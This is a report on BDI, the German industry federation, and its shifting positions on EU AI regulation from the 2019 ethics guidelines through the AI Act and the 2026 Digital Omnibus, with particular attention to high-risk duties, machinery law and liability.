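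The delay was also fairly short, since the group's recommendations on legal duties followed in June 2019 and the Commission's White Paper in February 2020. Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* reported that many members were disappointed with the White Paper. In it, Metzinger and a fellow member, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, complained that the Commission had not listened to its own experts. The AI Act that the Commission proposed in April 2021 included a ban on social scoring by public authorities, one of the uses that Metzinger and Bergmann had wanted to rule out in 2018.

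## What Plöger and BDI said about voluntary and binding rules

No public statement by Iris Plöger on the Ethics Guidelines, the White Paper or the AI Act is known, and BDI's positions on regulation cannot be assumed to be hers. Her recorded remarks on AI concern funding and do not address whether companies should have legal duties. In *The BDI calls for the promotion of AI startups*, an undated news item from the industrial trade fair Hannover Messe, she warned that Germany could lose ground to the United States and China. She thought that German basic research was strong but that too few of its findings reached industry, and she wanted policymakers to improve technology transfer and support AI start-ups.

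Plöger was still on BDI's executive board in 2025, according to that year's conference profile. It is unclear whether or when she left. Her portfolio included digitalisation and law, so the staff who wrote BDI's AI papers around that time probably reported to her. But the papers from 2024 to 2026 name those staff, not Plöger, as editors or contacts.

### From the Data Ethics Commission to the AI Act proposal

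While Plöger sat in the Brussels group, BDI also had a seat on the Data Ethics Commission, which advised the German government in 2018 and 2019. Most of the commission's experts sat in a personal capacity. According to FIfF, a German association of computer scientists, BDI was one of three institutional members, alongside the consumer federation vzbv and the federal data protection commissioner, and could send different people as needed. In October 2019 the commission recommended rules that become stricter as risk increases, including an EU regulation on algorithmic systems. BDI had heard the case for binding law months before the White Paper, though its membership does not prove that it supported the recommendations.

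In that February 2020 paper, the European Commission proposed two tests for high-risk AI. The system had to be used in a sector where significant risks were likely, such as healthcare or transport, and the particular use had to be risky too. Hospital appointment software would meet the first test but normally not the second. A few uses, such as recruitment and remote biometric identification, would count as high-risk in any sector. For high-risk systems, companies would have legal duties on training data, record-keeping, information, robustness and human oversight, and each system would need a check before it went on sale. For all other AI, the Commission suggested a voluntary label, whose requirements would bind only companies that chose to use it.

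BDI responded with *White Paper on AI of the European Commission* (2020) on 18 June 2020, a month before the expert group finished its work. BDI's notice for the paper announces a comprehensive assessment but gives no conclusions, so it does not show whether BDI accepted legal duties for high-risk AI at that point.

BDI welcomed the AI Act's risk-based approach in *EU rules for artificial intelligence*, written after the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. It thought that rules based on European values could give European companies an advantage, but it considered the definition of high-risk AI too broad. It argued that less risky industrial applications would come under the full set of duties, which would deter smaller companies and start-ups from developing them. In its November notice for *Proposal for a Regulation on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), BDI wrote that it saw "considerable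 need for improvement in many areas".

The first of these two texts gives no example of a harmless system that the proposal would have treated as high-risk. The simple uses of AI it mentions are detecting defects in production, sorting customers' e-mails and answering routine questions. None of these would normally have been high-risk, because that category was limited to safety components of regulated products and a list of sensitive uses such as hiring.

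### The demands of 2023

By July 2023 the EU institutions were negotiating the final text. *Kernforderungen zur EU-Regulierung Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2023), a joint paper by BDI and the employers' confederation BDA, contains nine core demands. The two associations again welcomed the risk-based approach and accepted that consumers' fundamental rights needed legal protection from generative AI. But most of their demands would have made the law narrower or easier to comply with.

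They wanted the law to define AI as systems that keep learning on their own, and to leave out technology long established in industry, such as robotics. This would have excluded many systems, because a manufacturer can train a model and then freeze it before installing it in a machine, which makes the machine easier to test. A robot arm that uses a frozen model to stop when a worker comes near would not have counted as AI.

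For high-risk systems, BDI and BDA wanted self-certification, in which the manufacturer checks its own system against the legal requirements and declares that it complies. They argued that compulsory checks by outside bodies cost money, delay innovation and hardly reduce risk, but gave no figures for this. They wanted to keep outside checks only for especially risky applications in particular sectors. The legal requirements would be binding, unlike ALTAI's questions, so an authority could later ask for a company's documents and penalise it if it had not complied.

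The associations also opposed a compulsory assessment of how a system affects fundamental rights, calling it unclear and already covered by other parts of the law. BDI thus opposed an idea that Plöger's group had asked governments to consider in 2019.

BDI and BDA rejected strict requirements for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies build on, where those requirements ignored the risk of the particular use. They argued that a developer cannot foresee every application, so the duties should depend on the application. But a machine builder that uses someone else's model cannot easily inspect its training data. Many of the companies BDI represents are in that position and could benefit from duties on the developer.

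The associations also asked for a transition period of 36 months instead of 24, and suggested 48 months for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, set transition periods of 24 months for most high-risk uses and 36 months for AI in such products.

### The case against a liability directive

The AI Act imposes duties on companies but does not itself entitle an injured person to damages. In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI liability directive to make claims for damages easier. Under the proposal, a court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. Under certain conditions, the court would also have presumed that the company's breach of duty caused the system's harmful output, unless the company proved otherwise.

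BDI wanted the EU to drop the proposal. Its *KI-Haftungsrichtlinie*, dated 4 December 2024, argued that there was no gap in the law. The AI Act already required extensive documentation, a new product liability directive covered software, and victims could still sue under national law. BDI wanted to see how these laws worked in practice before the EU added another. It feared "fishing expeditions", in which claimants demand documents in the hope of finding a case, and thought that companies with low-risk AI would follow the high-risk rules to be safe. If the negotiations continued, it wanted the presumption to apply only to high-risk AI.

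BDI used one binding law to argue against another, and complained about the first law's costs in the same paper. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Other business associations had also opposed it, so the timing is weak evidence of BDI's influence.

### One machine, two laws

BDI's main objection to the AI Act in 2026 was "double regulation". The robot arm with cameras shows how the argument works:

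1. The arm is a machine, so EU machinery law already applies. The manufacturer has to assess its hazards, design against them, compile technical documentation and show that the arm meets the safety requirements. For some safety functions, an outside body has to carry out the check.
2. The model that stops the arm is a safety component. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, it is high-risk if the product also needs an outside check under machinery law.
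3. The manufacturer then has further duties on risk management, training data, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. It also needs a quality management system and has to report serious incidents.
4. According to BDI, the manufacturer ends up documenting the same arm under two laws and following two sets of standards that may conflict, while testing bodies that are already at capacity get more work.

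In a press release during the 2026 negotiations, BDI's deputy director general, Holger Lösch, called for removing applications already regulated under machinery law from the AI Act's scope. He complained that lawmakers too often treated industrial AI like generic consumer applications.

BDI wanted a similar solution for other products. The AI Act's first annex lists product laws in two sections. For products in Section A, which included machinery, lifts, toys and medical devices, the high-risk duties apply directly. For those in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, the requirements apply only once the EU has written them into the product's own law. In *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), its February paper on the Commission's proposal to amend the Act, BDI asked the EU to merge the two sections and treat every product like those in Section B.

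The argument is strongest on paperwork, because two separate risk files for one arm would cost money without making anyone safer. It is weaker on the duties themselves, because many of the AI Act's duties go beyond those in product law. For example, an emergency stop protects the worker at the time, whereas a log of what the model detected helps an investigator find out why the arm failed to stop. The AI Act also allowed companies to build its checks into their existing risk and quality management. In the final Omnibus law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers wrote that the AI Act complements product law "without duplicating" it, but also that for machinery the two laws "might lead to overlaps".

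BEUC argued from the position of people harmed by AI, who usually cannot see how the system works and cannot enforce a company's voluntary promise. In the debate on the AI Act, it wanted duties for AI outside the high-risk class, more external checks instead of self-assessment, and rights to complain and obtain redress. It also wanted to ease the burden of proof for people claiming damages. BDI opposed nearly all of these proposals.

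BEUC's case is weaker for a robot arm in a factory, because the buyer is a company that can negotiate a contract and workplace safety law protects the staff. But machinery law also covers products that people use at home, such as robotic lawnmowers, and a parent whose child is injured by one has no safety engineer to question the manufacturer. So BDI's description of industrial AI as business-to-business does not fit everything it wanted to move out of the AI Act.

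### How the Omnibus ended

The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026. Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's approval on 29 June. The law entered into force on 27 July, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied. BDI had thought it unrealistic to pass the whole package in time and had asked the institutions to vote on the delay separately.

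| Issue | BDI's request, February 2026 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring | 24 months' delay, to August 2028 | 16 months' delay, to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 24 months' delay, to August 2029 | 12 months' delay, to 2 August 2028 |
| How to set the dates | Fixed dates, which the Commission cannot change by itself | Fixed dates |
| Products in Section A | Treat all of them like Section B | Only machinery moves to Section B |
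| Marking AI-generated content | 12 months' grace, including for new systems | Four months' grace, only for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 |

The machinery change was BDI's biggest success, but it was less than the exemption Lösch had wanted. The Commission now has to add AI requirements to the machinery regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. The amendments, reprinted in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, require the Commission to reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as data, logging, human oversight and incident reporting, and to keep the level of protection consistent with the Act. In principle, a machine manufacturer will not need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. The maker of the robot arm should therefore have one procedure to follow, but will probably still have to keep the logs.

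BDI's *AI Act Omnibus* described this change too loosely when it said that AI covered by the machinery regulation would no longer automatically be classified as high-risk. The AI Act's classification rule still applies to machinery. The change only moved the duties that follow from that classification to a different law.

For the other products in Section A, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where it will limit AI Act duties because product law already gives equivalent protection. Lawmakers also clarified what a safety component is. Software that only improves performance, or checks quality without affecting safety, does not fulfil a safety function. This partly meets BDI's 2021 complaint about less risky industrial applications.

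Business welcomed the longer deadlines, but industry associations had wanted more changes for industrial AI, and consumer advocates feared weaker protection, according to Table.Media's *Trilogue outcome on the AI Omnibus* (2026). The new date for AI in products falls 48 months after the AI Act entered into force, the period BDI and BDA had suggested in 2023, though they did not necessarily bring it about. On standards, BDI's warning that companies would not have enough time was well founded. Companies needed technical standards to show that they complied, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

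As of December 2026, the main duties for high-risk AI do not yet apply. The AI Act's original bans have applied since February 2025, its rules for general-purpose models since August 2025, and most of its other provisions since 2 August 2026. On 2 December 2026, a new ban took effect on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Providers of older generative systems also had to start marking their output that day.

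### Whether BDI changed its view

BDI's known positions begin in 2021, when it welcomed the risk-based approach. In its papers from then until 2026, it accepted a binding law and tried to narrow it. In August 2025, it even called for a "well-regulated" AI ecosystem in the notice for its *Artificial Intelligence as a driver of transformation in the EU* (2025). It did not offer ethics guidelines as a substitute for the law, so the charge of ethics washing does not fit these papers well. Its view in 2018 and 2019, when the expert group wrote the Guidelines, is unknown, so the papers do not show that BDI moved from preferring voluntary rules to accepting binding ones.

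Some of BDI's demands did become tougher. In 2023 it criticised the fundamental rights assessment as unclear, and in February 2026 it asked the EU to delete the requirement. It argued that companies already had to assess the effects of processing personal data, and that this assessment raised practically the same concerns. The two assessments overlap, but an AI system can also affect people's rights in ways that have little to do with how it handles their data. The AI Act already let companies reuse the data protection assessment where the two overlapped.

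BDI's comments on Germany's implementing law show a similar change. In October 2025, BDI wanted the law passed quickly and supported the Federal Network Agency as the central supervisor (*Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU)2024/1689*, 2025). It preferred that agency to the data protection authorities, which it said had no experience of product regulation and had not proved friendly to innovation. It also wrote that supervisors should do more than impose penalties. By March 2026, it wanted penalties to be only a secondary task for supervisors and national fines limited strictly to what enforcement required (*Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU)2024/1689*, 2026).

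In both comments, BDI objected to letting supervisors classify a system as high-risk against the manufacturer's assessment. It feared that this would make an already difficult distinction harder, and asked for pragmatic enforcement in dialogue with companies. But if supervisors could not overrule a manufacturer, the company could avoid the law's main binding duties by deciding that its system was not high-risk.
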